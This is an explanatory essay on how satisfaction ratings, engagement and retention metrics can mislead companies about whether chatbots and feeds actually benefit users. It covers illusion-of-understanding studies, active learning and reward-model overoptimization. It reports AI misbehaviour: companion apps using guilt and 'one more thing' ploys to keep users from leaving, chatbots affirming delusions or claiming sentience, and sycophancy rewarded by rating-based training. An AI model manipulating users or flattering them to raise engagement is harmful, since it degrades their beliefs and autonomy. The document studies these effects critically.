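Steven Sloman, one of the original researchers, discusses the conflict in Sloman and Vives (2022). Either set of results may have been a fluke, though he and his colleagues had found the effect three times, and the three studies that failed to find it had larger samples. The effect may also have been real in 2012 but disappeared as the political climate changed. That is hard to rule out, but the larger, preregistered studies deserve more weight.

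People who have just discovered their own ignorance do not necessarily become easier to persuade. Humiston's *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion* started from the hypothesis that they would become more open, but its title gives the opposite result.

Even so, the illusion itself replicated well in these studies. Crawford and Ruscio's participants lowered their ratings of their own understanding, as Rozenblit and Keil's had. The further claim that participants would then change their opinions did not replicate.

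### Felt and tested understanding of AI answers

In seven experiments with 10,462 people, Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun (2025) had participants learn about a topic using either a language model or ordinary web search, then write advice about it. In *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, Melumad reports that people who used a language model developed shallower knowledge. Their advice was shorter, contained fewer facts and was more generic. The abstract in Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) says the risk of shallower knowledge exists even when both tools present the same core facts. Melumad and Yun think this is because a summary spares users the work of finding sources and fitting them together.

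Researchers showed 1,501 people advice written by people who had used either a language model or web search, without telling them which. Readers found the advice from language-model users less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it (infoDOCKET, 2025). These are ratings too, and people tend to rate longer texts higher, so some of the difference may come from length. The writers also had little reason to try hard, since their pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice (PsyPost, *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*).

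The people who used a language model also felt that they had learned less, which doesn't fit the illusion of understanding. A company that had asked both groups how much they learned would have ranked the two tools in the same order as the readers did. So self-ratings can rank two tools correctly by how much they teach, while still being too high for both. The web searchers may also have overestimated their learning, given what Fisher and Eliseev found about searching, though the quality of their advice suggests that they did learn more than the language model users.

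*More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a study in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported feeling significantly more mentally engaged with the material but did worse on tests than a control group that studied in the traditional way. Engagement here means how involved the students said they felt, not usage logged by the product.

The most direct comparisons of felt and actual understanding come from research on explainable AI, meaning systems that explain their decisions. Researchers can test understanding by asking people to predict what a system will decide in new cases. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites a study by Chromik and colleagues in which people felt they understood a system after reading its explanations but predicted its decisions poorly.

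*Does Explanation Correctness Matter* (2026) reports an experiment that varied how correct the explanations were. Participants who saw the less correct ones were substantially worse at predicting the AI's decisions, but their sense of understanding fell more gradually:

| Correctness of the explanations | Participants who agreed or strongly agreed that they understood how the AI works |
|---|---|
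| 100% | 59% |
| 70% | 40% |
| 55% | 37% |

Fewer people claimed to understand when the explanations were worse, but self-ratings barely distinguished explanations that were 70% correct from ones that were 55% correct. Individual self-ratings correlated with test scores only when the explanations were fully correct and participants predicted the decisions accurately, and even then the correlation was weak to moderate (.21 to .33). A participant's feeling of understanding was therefore uninformative when the explanations were bad, which is when a company most needs a warning.

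These participants were learning how an AI makes decisions, not about refrigerators or medicines. A chatbot's explanation may be easier to check against what a user already knows. If so, her sense of understanding could be a better guide than the participants' was.

### When to ask

Satisfaction questions usually appear straight after an answer. At that point the user has followed the explanation, can still see it on her screen, and has not yet had to use it. She is therefore likely to give her rating when the illusion is strongest.

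Suppose the researcher asks Leila to explain, without looking back, how her refrigerator keeps food cold. She gets as far as the liquid in the pipes, can't say what the compressor is for, and lowers her rating from 6 to 3. The chatbot's answer hasn't changed, and she knows no less than she did a few minutes earlier. A company that asks for her rating before she tries to explain will record a 6, and one that asks afterwards will record a 3, which better reflects what she can do with the answer.

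Companies that rely on satisfaction scores have an incentive not to invite users to explain a chatbot's answers back. Doing so would probably lower satisfaction, even if those users ended up with a better idea of what they did and didn't understand. Few users would bother anyway, since the programmers in Google's logs rated fewer than one turn in a hundred when rating took only a click. A company could instead pay a small panel to explain answers back before rating them, and use the gap between those ratings and its ordinary satisfaction scores to judge how much the ordinary scores overstate understanding.

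Even asking people to explain what they read would catch only missing knowledge. Tomas, who read that brandy warms the body by getting the blood moving, could have repeated this explanation without hesitating. Doing so would have given him no reason to lower his rating, because his account was wrong but had no gaps.

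## Methods that improve judgment and are liked less

Several methods improve judgment by making people do more of the work, such as asking them to explain an answer back, check a claim, recall something without looking it up, or respond to an objection. People feel the effort at once, but the benefit may come only weeks later, when they need what they learned, or they may never see it. If checking an answer stops someone from taking two medicines that interact, nothing happens, and she has no way of knowing what she avoided.

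Sometimes the benefit itself feels like a loss. In the number puzzle, people who saw random triples became much less confident in their wrong guesses, which improved their calibration but was probably unpleasant. A rating collected right after an answer therefore reflects all the effort a method takes and little of its benefit.

### Feeling of learning and tested learning

In a 2019 study, Louis Deslauriers and colleagues taught the same physics students through both lectures and active classes, in which the students worked on problems themselves. The students scored higher on tests after the active class but felt they had learned more from the lecture. Because each student attended both kinds of class, one group being brighter or more generous with its ratings can't explain the difference.

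A university that chose between the two classes by asking students how much they had learned would have chosen the lecture, which was the worse option. This is a more serious problem than the one in the research on student evaluations of teaching, where ratings gave universities little information about learning.

Students elsewhere have reacted similarly. *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction* compares courses with more and less group activity. In courses with little group activity, 77% of students agreed that they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in courses with a lot. Students in the active courses were also slightly less likely to find the material useful or important. These figures show only an association, because students in the two kinds of course may have differed in other ways. The finding in the title also suggests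 that some of the dislike depends on how well the teacher runs the activities.

An active method may also improve learning without changing ratings. Allen and Baughman (2016), in *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, compared two versions of a statistics workshop. In the active version, students took part in a computer-based experiment and analysed their own class's data, while in the other they heard about the experiment and analysed ready-made data. Allen and Baughman randomly assigned tutorial groups to the versions, and 39 students filled in a questionnaire afterwards. The active version was associated with more knowledge and confidence, but not with better evaluations or greater satisfaction. With so few students, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in satisfaction.

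But people don't always like active teaching less. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomized trial in which students also experienced both methods, medical students felt they had learned more in the active sessions. The researchers suggest that these students may be better at judging their own learning, since all of them had at least a bachelor's degree and a year of medical school. The questionnaire may also explain the result, because its "feeling of learning" score combined self-perceived learning with enjoyment, the instructor's effectiveness and whether students wanted all their courses taught that way. A student who only enjoyed a session more would therefore have given it a higher score.

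Structure can also make extra work feel easier. *A Sandwich-model experiment with personal response systems on epigenetics* describes a lecture during which students answered questions. They made more positive comments than a control group and said they enjoyed the interaction. The control group's class was less time-intensive, but its students were more likely to find the topic difficult and seemed overwhelmed by its detail and pace. Students may therefore dislike confusion more than extra work.

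### Desirable difficulties

The psychologist Robert Bjork uses the term desirable difficulties for conditions that make practice harder but help people remember what they practised. Examples include spreading study over several days, mixing different types of problem, and testing oneself instead of rereading. A student who mixes types of problem makes more mistakes than one who does twenty of the same kind in a row, but she also practises choosing the right method, which she will have to do in the exam. Bjork distinguishes performance during practice from learning, which becomes visible only later. A difficulty is desirable only if the learner can overcome it.

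A chatbot can have the opposite effect, improving performance at first and worsening it later. UA.News' *After AI help, participants skipped tasks without chatbot more often* summarizes three randomized experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, 354 people worked on 12 fraction problems, and some of the participants had a chatbot that could give answers or hints. The researchers then switched the chatbot off without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The chatbot users solved more problems and skipped fewer than the others while they had it, but solved fewer and skipped more after they lost it.

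The second experiment, with 667 people, produced similar results after excluding anyone who couldn't solve the simplest problems, especially when the chatbot had given answers and not just hints. The third, with 201 people, found lower persistence in reading comprehension too. Ratings collected while people still had the chatbot would not have shown the harm in any of the three experiments.

The experiments lasted only 13 to 15 minutes each, so they can't show whether the effect persists. Participants also knew there was no penalty for wrong answers, and some may have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing their help. The study's author Grace Liu, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, and her colleagues suggest that people who get used to instant answers may come to see slower methods as inefficient. If they are right, using an easy tool could also lower people's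 ratings of a demanding one.

### Thinking before seeing the advice

People often accept an AI system's recommendation even when it is wrong, which researchers call overreliance. Showing the system's reasons may not fix this, because people can skim reasons as easily as an answer. Cognitive forcing makes people think before they accept the advice, for example by asking for their own decision first, making them wait for the recommendation, or showing it only if they ask.

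*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared cognitive forcing with simpler designs that explained the AI's recommendations. Forcing reduced overreliance significantly more than explanations did, but people tended to trust and prefer the systems they performed worse with. A company that chose its interface by user preference would therefore have tended to choose one that left people more reliant on bad advice.

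People high in need for cognition, meaning that they enjoy thinking hard, gained disproportionately from cognitive forcing. Results can therefore improve on average even when many users put in extra effort and gain little.

That work predates ChatGPT, but overreliance persists. The article *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* covers experiments with 1,372 people and more than 9,500 trials. Participants accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time. The researchers think fluent, confident answers make people less inclined to examine them.

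Some newer designs try to bring the same friction into a conversation. *Suggestive answers strategy in human-chatbot interaction* reports a test of a chatbot whose answers gave users hints. People who used it spent longer on their decisions than users of the three other versions. They also looked for information more often and wrote longer opinions than users of the plain chatbot, and more of them considered both the pros and the cons. A few participants complained that the chatbots' answers seemed unreliable or were hard to read. The results show that users put in more effort, but not necessarily that they made better decisions.

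Other researchers give people a way to check the chatbot. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, who found that people trusted more conversational chatbots more, even when the information was "ridiculously wrong". A verification tool helped make people more sceptical, so it could lower their opinion of a product, as search results did in the search experiment.

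### Learning more and liking it less

The physics students misjudged how much they had learned, but Hall and Hart's October 2026 experiment suggests that people might judge this correctly and still prefer the easier option. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees"; Lee, 2026) describes how 438 people each chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their thinking, one challenged it, and the third was a popular model with no special instructions.

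People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and developed their thoughts in more depth. Hall and Hart interpret the writing as a sign of greater mental effort, although people may also write more when they have to defend themselves.

If the challenged participants did learn as much as they felt they had, the gap between learning and liking comes from what people want from a conversation. A company could then fix the problem fairly simply by asking users what they had learned as well as whether they liked the answer. That would not have worked in the physics classes, where students misjudged how much they had learned.

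The experiment can't show which problem is more common. Hall and Hart measured how much people felt they had learned, not whether they understood their relationship better or made a better decision. Each person used only one chatbot, so nobody chose a more pleasant conversation over learning. Lee adds that the experiment covered one conversation on one kind of topic, and that people might come to trust a challenging chatbot over months of use.

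The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one on liking, enjoyment and mental effort. This matches Naveed and Fain's finding that users rated the default version of their chatbot about as highly as the sycophantic ones. Developers may be able to change the default easily. Lee cites a test by Lorenzo De La Rosa and Vijay Madisetti, who ran 1,280 simulated conversations between eight models and users with delusional beliefs. Instructing the models not to reinforce beliefs to please the user cut replies that affirmed the delusions by 73.8%, and also having them check their own replies raised the reduction to 77%. But simulated users can't stop using a product, and Lee points out that a company may hesitate to adopt a default that its customers enjoy less.

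Challenging people doesn't have to be unpleasant, though. *Effectiveness and User Experience of a Smoking Cessation Chatbot* compares a confrontational chatbot with one that used motivational interviewing, a gentler style of counselling. Almost all participants enjoyed the conversation, and only a few of those who used the confrontational version said they felt coerced.

### The right to decline effort

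Effort is a real drawback, and people who refuse it aren't necessarily making a mistake. Someone who asks a chatbot for a synonym seldom wants a vocabulary lesson. Someone who has had a terrible day may want comfort, and Lee accepts that a chatbot that starts with objections could be accurate but cruel. After the experiments with fractions, a reader sarcastically told Live Science (2026) that researchers should also investigate whether shovels make people less motivated to dig with their hands.

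The reader has a point about fractions, since a person who will always have a calculator loses little by doing less arithmetic. The comparison is weaker for beliefs because someone who digs with a shovel can see the hole, but someone who accepts a chatbot's claim often can't tell whether it is true.

Whether checking is worth the effort depends on how often the chatbot is wrong and how serious a mistake would be. In an invented example, 5% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, and Omar can use a version that makes him check each answer, which takes 10 minutes and always catches the error. A bad film recommendation would waste an hour of his time, while a wrong answer about a visa rule would cause him 20 hours of extra work.

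| | Film | Visa rule |
|---|---|---|
| Time that checking takes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Time that checking saves on average, if 5% of answers are wrong | 3 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Time that Omar expects to save, if he thinks only 0.5% are wrong | 0.3 minutes | 6 minutes |

Omar is right to resent checking the film, and a tool that made him do it would deserve a low rating. If he knows how often the chatbot is wrong, he will be glad to check the visa rule. But if he thinks it is wrong only once in 200 answers, checking the rule will also seem like a waste of time, and he will give the tool a low rating it doesn't deserve. So users can be entitled to refuse the effort even when their low ratings are poor evidence that it is wasted.

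Users are less entitled to refuse these methods when a mistake would mainly harm someone else. A doctor may find it tiresome to record her own diagnosis before she sees the AI's, but a wrong diagnosis would harm her patient more than her.

The consequences can be serious even when they fall on users themselves. Lee cites a South Korean survey of 1,019 people who had used generative AI in the previous month. Of these, 44.1% had used it for mental health or counselling, and 17.8% of that group said they had followed its advice in a major decision such as leaving a job or ending a relationship. The survey doesn't show whether the advice was bad or just confirmed what people already wanted to do. But for decisions like these, many people would accept some discomfort if they knew the chatbot tended to agree with them.

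A low rating is fair when a tool demands effort and gives nothing in return. Particle.news' *New Studies Find Sycophantic Chatbots Boost User Certainty as Disempowerment Cases Rise* reports that in experiments by Rathje and colleagues on political opinions, disagreeable chatbots reduced people's enjoyment and their intention to use the chatbots again. Some of those chatbots offered no facts, and someone who was contradicted for several minutes without learning anything new had good reason to dislike the conversation. People also have good reason to dislike a tool that quizzes them on things they already know or gives hints they can't follow.

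Lee proposes letting users choose how much a chatbot challenges them, while limiting how readily it agrees by default in counselling and in conversations about important decisions. This would respect people who don't want the effort. However, the people who choose more challenge will probably be those who already enjoy thinking hard, and most others will keep the company's default.

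## Clicks, time spent and return visits

A company that distrusts ratings can instead look at what people do, but their behavior can mislead it too, because people sometimes use a product more when it serves them worse.

### A search engine that got worse

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a test at Microsoft's search engine, Bing. It was an A/B test, which splits users at random between two versions of a product. A bug gave one group very poor search results, yet that group's distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and its revenue per user by more than 30%. A team that judged the test by queries and revenue would have released the buggy version. Bing's executives had set two main long-term goals, a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search.

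When the search results were bad, people searched again because they hadn't found what they wanted, and they clicked on more ads because the ads looked more relevant by comparison. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and takes in more money until its customers go elsewhere.

To find a better measure, they split the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

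A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. In an A/B test, the company decides how many users see each version, so the number of users doesn't measure quality. Queries per session can rise because people are struggling and fall because they found the answer quickly or gave up. Sessions per user is the easiest of the three to interpret, since satisfied people should come back more often. Bing made it a key part of its standard for judging experiments.

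In an invented example, people normally have 20 sessions a month with 2 queries each, or 40 queries. After a bug, they have 19 sessions with 2.4 queries each, or 45.6 queries. Queries per user have risen by 14%, although people are coming back 5% less often. For the real bug, Kohavi and colleagues report only queries and revenue, so their case for measuring sessions per user rests more on this reasoning than on the experiment.

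Even a plain count of clicks can be wrong. In another Bing test, new code slowed the page slightly whenever someone clicked on a result, yet recorded clicks went up. Browsers such as Chrome and Safari often cancel the message that reports a click once the user moves to the next page. The delay gave more of those messages time to arrive, so Bing missed fewer clicks.

### Satisfied searchers who click nothing

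A search that ends without a click may have succeeded because the results page itself met the user's need, though search companies usually count it as a failure. For example, someone who wants tomorrow's weather may read it at the top of the page. Li, Huffman and Tokuda call this good abandonment in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (2009). They studied searches from three locales and found that possible good abandonments made up a significant portion of all abandoned searches. The rate was higher on phones than on PCs in every locale.

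Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search*, point out that most measures of search satisfaction rely on clicks and time spent on a page, which is a problem when people find their answer on the results page and leave without clicking. The problem gets worse as search companies try to answer more questions on the results page, since each such improvement removes clicks.

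The problem is more general with chatbots, which have no results to click on. If a user leaves after one message, the log looks the same whether they read a correct answer or gave up. Longer conversations aren't a reliable sign of success either, since the frustrated programmers at Google had the longest ones. Treating silence as satisfaction wouldn't help much, because a searcher can also leave satisfied with a wrong figure.

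### An impulsive self and a reflective one

Bing's users searched more because they had to, but people may also keep using a product because they find it hard to stop. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models that case mathematically and compares it to a party where a guest absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that she loves them and refills the bowl, while she was hoping that he would take it away.

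The platform in the model aims only to make its users happy. Real social media companies also need people to spend time on their platforms, because they earn most of their revenue from advertising, as ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) explains. Kleinberg and colleagues leave this motive out to show that a well-meaning company can make the same mistake if it infers what people want from what they do.

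Their user looks at a series of posts or videos, one after another, and has two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the item in front of it. The reflective self decides whether to visit the platform in the first place, and its judgment defines the user's real interests. Four numbers describe a visit:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self.
- *W* is the value of what she could be doing instead.
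- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which then goes straight on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness.

The visit has two phases. Until the reflective self has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − q) items on average, the user gains v − W from each item. After that she gets nothing from the content and loses W on every item, but she can't leave until one fails to hook her. This adds another p/(1 − p) items on average. Therefore

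average length of a visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average benefit of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

If the benefit would be negative, the reflective self stays away. The platform can observe only the length. Suppose, to take invented values, that v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9, and the platform gradually makes its content more moreish:

| Chance that an item hooks the user (p) | Average items per visit | Average benefit per visit |
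|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

The company sees visits grow longer with every change until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the setting with the longest visits leaves the user with a benefit of exactly zero. With these values, visits at that setting average 20 items.

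Now suppose the platform improves its content instead, so that nothing hooks the impulsive self but the reflective self stays interested for longer (q = 0.95). The average visit is again 20 items, and the benefit is 20. The company can't tell from the length of visits which of the two platforms it has built.

Longer visits aren't always bad in the model. Some content appeals to both selves, and then moreishness can go along with greater benefit, up to a point. So a company would need other evidence about how its content affects people before it could interpret the time they spend on it.

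This simple theory assumes that the items at the end of a visit are much like those at the start, and that the user knows roughly whether her visits are worthwhile. Another limitation is that the reflective self judges value, which is different from truth. Someone may decide, after calm reflection, that she spent a good hour with a chatbot that agreed with all her mistakes. A company that could observe the reflective self would learn whether she was glad she came, but not whether her beliefs had become more accurate.

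### Feeds ranked by engagement and by stated preference

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked 806 American users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023 whether they wanted the tweets that the platform's algorithm picked for them. Twitter ranked tweets by how likely a user was to reply to, retweet or linger on them, and its own experiments had shown that this ranking increased the time people spent on the site. The researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each person. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that the person followed, then mixed the two sets and asked about every tweet.

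The algorithm, which ranked tweets by engagement, picked ones that were angrier than the recent tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations), more partisan (0.24) and more hostile to the reader's political opponents (0.24). They also left readers feeling worse about those opponents (0.17). When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, readers rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall (0.06), but rated its political tweets lower than the recent political ones (−0.18).

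Milli and colleagues simulated one possible remedy, ranking by what people say they want. They kept the ten tweets that each person most wanted to see, out of the roughly twenty that the person had judged. These were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's selection. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and the hostility that disappeared was mostly aimed at the reader's own side. Tweets attacking the other side were about as common as before, and people felt no better about their opponents.

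A feed ranked by what users say they want would be calmer and probably better liked, but it might also show people fewer opinions they disagree with. People seem to prefer agreement when they choose deliberately as well as when they click, much as they do when they rate chatbots. The simulation by Milli and colleagues had only about twenty tweets per person, half of them chosen for engagement, so it may have had few polite tweets from the other side to show. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side.

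The study measured reactions at a single moment, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram that ran for up to three months found no significant effect of the ranking algorithm on hostility between political camps, which gives some reason to doubt that the feelings Milli and colleagues measured would last.

More recent work suggests that a platform can show less toxic content without making users less satisfied. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month experiment with a feed that gave less prominence to very prolific posters and toxic posts. The feed cut people's exposure to toxic content, and they enjoyed the platform as much as before.

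Hostile content can still be accurate, and none of these experiments checked whether people ended up with truer beliefs. The closest evidence concerns the quality of news. In *New research uncovers a seemingly universal preference for lower-quality news*, Dolan (2025) reports on an analysis of engagement with millions of posts on seven platforms. If people engage more with worse sources, a feed ranked by engagement will tend to show them more of those sources, whatever its effect on their mood.

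### Long conversations with chatbots

For a chatbot, the nearest thing to time spent is the number of messages. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) examines 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. About half of the logs included pseudoscientific theories, for example about travelling faster than light. Some of these people exchanged tens of thousands of messages within a few months, so by message count they were highly engaged users.

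The researchers had a language model label each message, then estimated how much longer conversations continued after each kind of message, adjusting for the message's position in the conversation. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. Conversations also continued for longer after the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient.

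This is a correlation. Declarations of love may keep people talking, but people who are already attached to a chatbot are also more likely to declare love and to keep talking. Moore and colleagues say such topics could promote excessive use or result from it. The 19 people studied came forward because they had been harmed, so their logs can't show how common any of this is. The logs do show that very long conversations can accompany very false beliefs.

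*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, reply when a user says goodbye. A language model posed as the user and said goodbye 200 times to each app. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies used manipulation, such as guilt, to try to keep the user from leaving. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did this.

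Next, 1,161 people chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The researchers chose its reply at random from six, and people could leave at once or carry on for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies (the neutral one was slightly different) and said how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit (0 to 100) |
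|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say first | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains that it got no answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to go | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one. People were randomly assigned to replies, so the replies must have caused the difference. Enjoyment didn't explain it. The promise of one more thing kept people by making them curious, and some of the other replies made them angry enough to answer back. In about three quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, users had repeated that they were leaving. A product that measures engagement by counting messages would include those repeated goodbyes.

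The paid participants talked to a stranger for about 15 minutes, and the extra time was at most 90 seconds. Nobody measured what they believed afterwards. But the experiment shows that a company can raise engagement by changing a single line that gives the user nothing she enjoys or needs.

### The case for return visits

People eventually notice when they are being tricked, so a company that tracks return visits over months may discover problems that a week of clicks hides. Linden (2012) recalls that pop-up ads won A/B tests at Amazon because they raised revenue in the very short term. Amazon kept the ads for months, then removed them when longer measurement showed that they were hurting both customers' happiness and revenue.

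Users also seem to remember bad experiences. A bug in one Bing experiment gave people a really bad one, and three months later their use of the search engine still hadn't fully recovered. This is the best argument for using retention to measure quality, because a product that keeps giving people bad experiences should lose them, whatever they click on.

The argument needs users to notice the failure. Anyone can see a pop-up ad or a page of useless results, but a wrong answer that reads well is another matter. Suppose, in an invented example, that each time a user notices a wrong answer there is a 20% chance that she gives up on the chatbot. One version gives her two wrong answers a month, and a better version gives her one. The table shows how many users would remain after a month:

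| | Two wrong answers a month | One wrong answer a month |
|---|---|---|
| Users notice every wrong answer | 64% | 80% |
| Users notice one wrong answer in ten | 96% | 98% |

If people notice every error, the better version keeps 16 more users in every hundred than the worse one. If they notice one error in ten, the gap shrinks to 2, and almost any other difference could outweigh it. If the better version also corrected people in a way that drove off 3% of them, it would keep about 95%, fewer than the worse version. A company that chose which model to release by retention alone would then pick the one with twice as many errors.

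A difference that small is also hard to detect. Kohavi and colleagues found that running a test for longer didn't make their estimate of the change in sessions per user more precise. The uncertainty depends on how much users vary relative to the average, divided by the square root of the number of users. A longer test includes more users, but sessions per user also vary more from person to person, and the two effects roughly cancel out. To get a more precise estimate, the company has to put more users into the test each day.

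For a harm to reduce retention, users also have to mind it enough to leave. People in the companion experiments rated the "one more thing" reply as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye, but they were no more inclined to quit. Selecting for retention might therefore remove a chatbot that pretends to grab users by the arm but not one that uses the most effective tactic. The model with two selves suggests that retention may also fall late, because the user keeps visiting as long as she gets any benefit at all. Real users have different limits, so a company would probably see a gradual decline, but even the first to leave may already have had many visits that did them little good.

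Return visits also depend on whether users have somewhere else to go. A dissatisfied searcher can switch to a rival search engine in seconds. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, followed 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. Participants described real benefits, such as low cost and a listener who didn't judge them, and many also recognized risks such as dependence and one-sided validation. Most carried on anyway, because therapy was too expensive or had long waiting lists, or because they didn't want to burden their friends. One wanted a person to talk to and had nobody. Eighteen interview volunteers can't represent all users, but a company that counted their return visits would be measuring the shortage of affordable therapists along with the quality of its chatbot.

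## Training a system on ratings or retention

A misleading measure does limited damage if a company only monitors it. But companies also use ratings and return visits to train the next version of a chatbot, so whatever users reward becomes more common in its answers, whether or not it improves accuracy.

### The rating loop

The process repeats with each new version:

1. Users or paid raters judge answers, for example by choosing between two of them or clicking a thumb.
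2. The developer fits a reward model to these judgments. A reward model predicts which answers people will prefer, often with the same Bradley–Terry formula that leaderboards use to rank chatbots.
3. The chatbot answers a large number of prompts and the reward model scores the answers. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely.
4. The developer makes several candidate versions and tries the promising ones on a small share of users in an A/B test. The version with the best ratings and usage figures goes out to everyone.
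5. People rate the new version's answers, and these ratings go into the next round.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes roughly this process for ChatGPT. User ratings are only one of the training signals. OpenAI also scores answers on whether they are correct, safe and in line with its written rules, and decides how much each signal counts.

Users' preferences can shape a system twice, in training and when the company chooses which version to release. Retention is easier to use for choosing a release than for training, because a user's return a week later is hard to attribute to any one answer. This process can also change who rates the system, since people who dislike flattery may stop using a version that flatters them, and their negative ratings are then lost.

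### Why selection widens the gap

A simple invented model shows what picking by rating does. Suppose that

rating = benefit + appeal

where benefit is epistemic benefit and appeal is everything else that makes people like an answer, such as its fluency, length, confidence and agreement. Candidate versions vary in both. The standard deviation is 1 for benefit and 2 for appeal, both follow a normal distribution, and they are unrelated.

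If a rating is the sum of benefit and appeal, which vary independently with standard deviations of 1 and 2, ratings have a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²), or 2.236. A company makes 16 candidates and releases the one with the highest rating. The best of 16 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.766 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's rating is about 3.9 points above that of an average candidate. Benefit accounts for one fifth of the variance in ratings, so about 0.8 points of the gain come from benefit and the rest from appeal.

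Choosing by rating leaves users better off than they would be with an average candidate. But a company that could choose by benefit directly would have gained 1.8 points, and the rating gain is five times the actual benefit gain. The gap between the two gains grows with the number of candidates. With 1,000 candidates, the winner's rating is 7.2 points above average and its benefit only 1.4.

The result is worse if appeal and benefit pull against each other, for example because the more agreeable candidates are also the ones that abandon correct answers. If r is the correlation between the two, the average change in benefit from picking the best of 16 is

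1.766 × (1 + 2r) ÷ √(5 + 4r)

| Correlation between benefit and appeal | Gain in rating | Change in benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9 | +0.8 |
| −0.3 | 3.4 | +0.4 |
| −0.5 | 3.1 | 0 |
| −0.6 | 2.8 | −0.2 |
| −0.8 | 2.4 | −0.8 |

If the correlation between appeal and benefit is below −0.5, the company releases a version that users like more than the average candidate but that benefits them less. The threshold is minus the standard deviation of benefit divided by that of appeal, so if the candidates varied four times as much in appeal as in benefit, a correlation below −0.25 would be enough. Appeal could easily vary that much more than benefit among versions of one chatbot that know much the same things and differ mainly in manner. Outsiders cannot easily tell what the correlation is among any real company's candidates.

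### Overoptimized reward models

Actual training can help at first and do harm later, whereas in the invented model harder selection always moves benefit in the same direction. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as the stage at which raising the proxy reward lowers the true reward.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this using a fixed reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of human raters. They trained proxy reward models on the gold model's preferences, optimized answers to score well with a proxy, and then checked how the gold model scored those answers. As training moved the chatbot further from its starting point, the gold score rose roughly with the square root of the distance (measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence) and then fell.

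They optimized with best-of-n sampling and with reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, much as the company in the invented example kept the best of 16. Reinforcement learning was slower both to improve and to overshoot over the same distance. The relationship between proxy score and gold score was similar for both methods. Larger chatbots gave better answers overall but overshot by about as much as small ones.

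The decline probably happens because the reward model learns from answers the chatbot gave before training. As training changes the chatbot, the reward model has to score answers unlike any it learned from, and the chatbot drifts towards answers that the reward model wrongly scores high. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* notes that researchers have found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on people's choices, without a reward model.

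The experiment measures only part of the problem because it treats the gold model's preferences as the truth. In practice there are two gaps, one between the reward model and the people it imitates, and another between what those people like and what does them good. More ratings and a bigger reward model can narrow the first gap, but a perfect copy of the raters would still reward the agreement and confident prose they like.

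### What raters' choices reward

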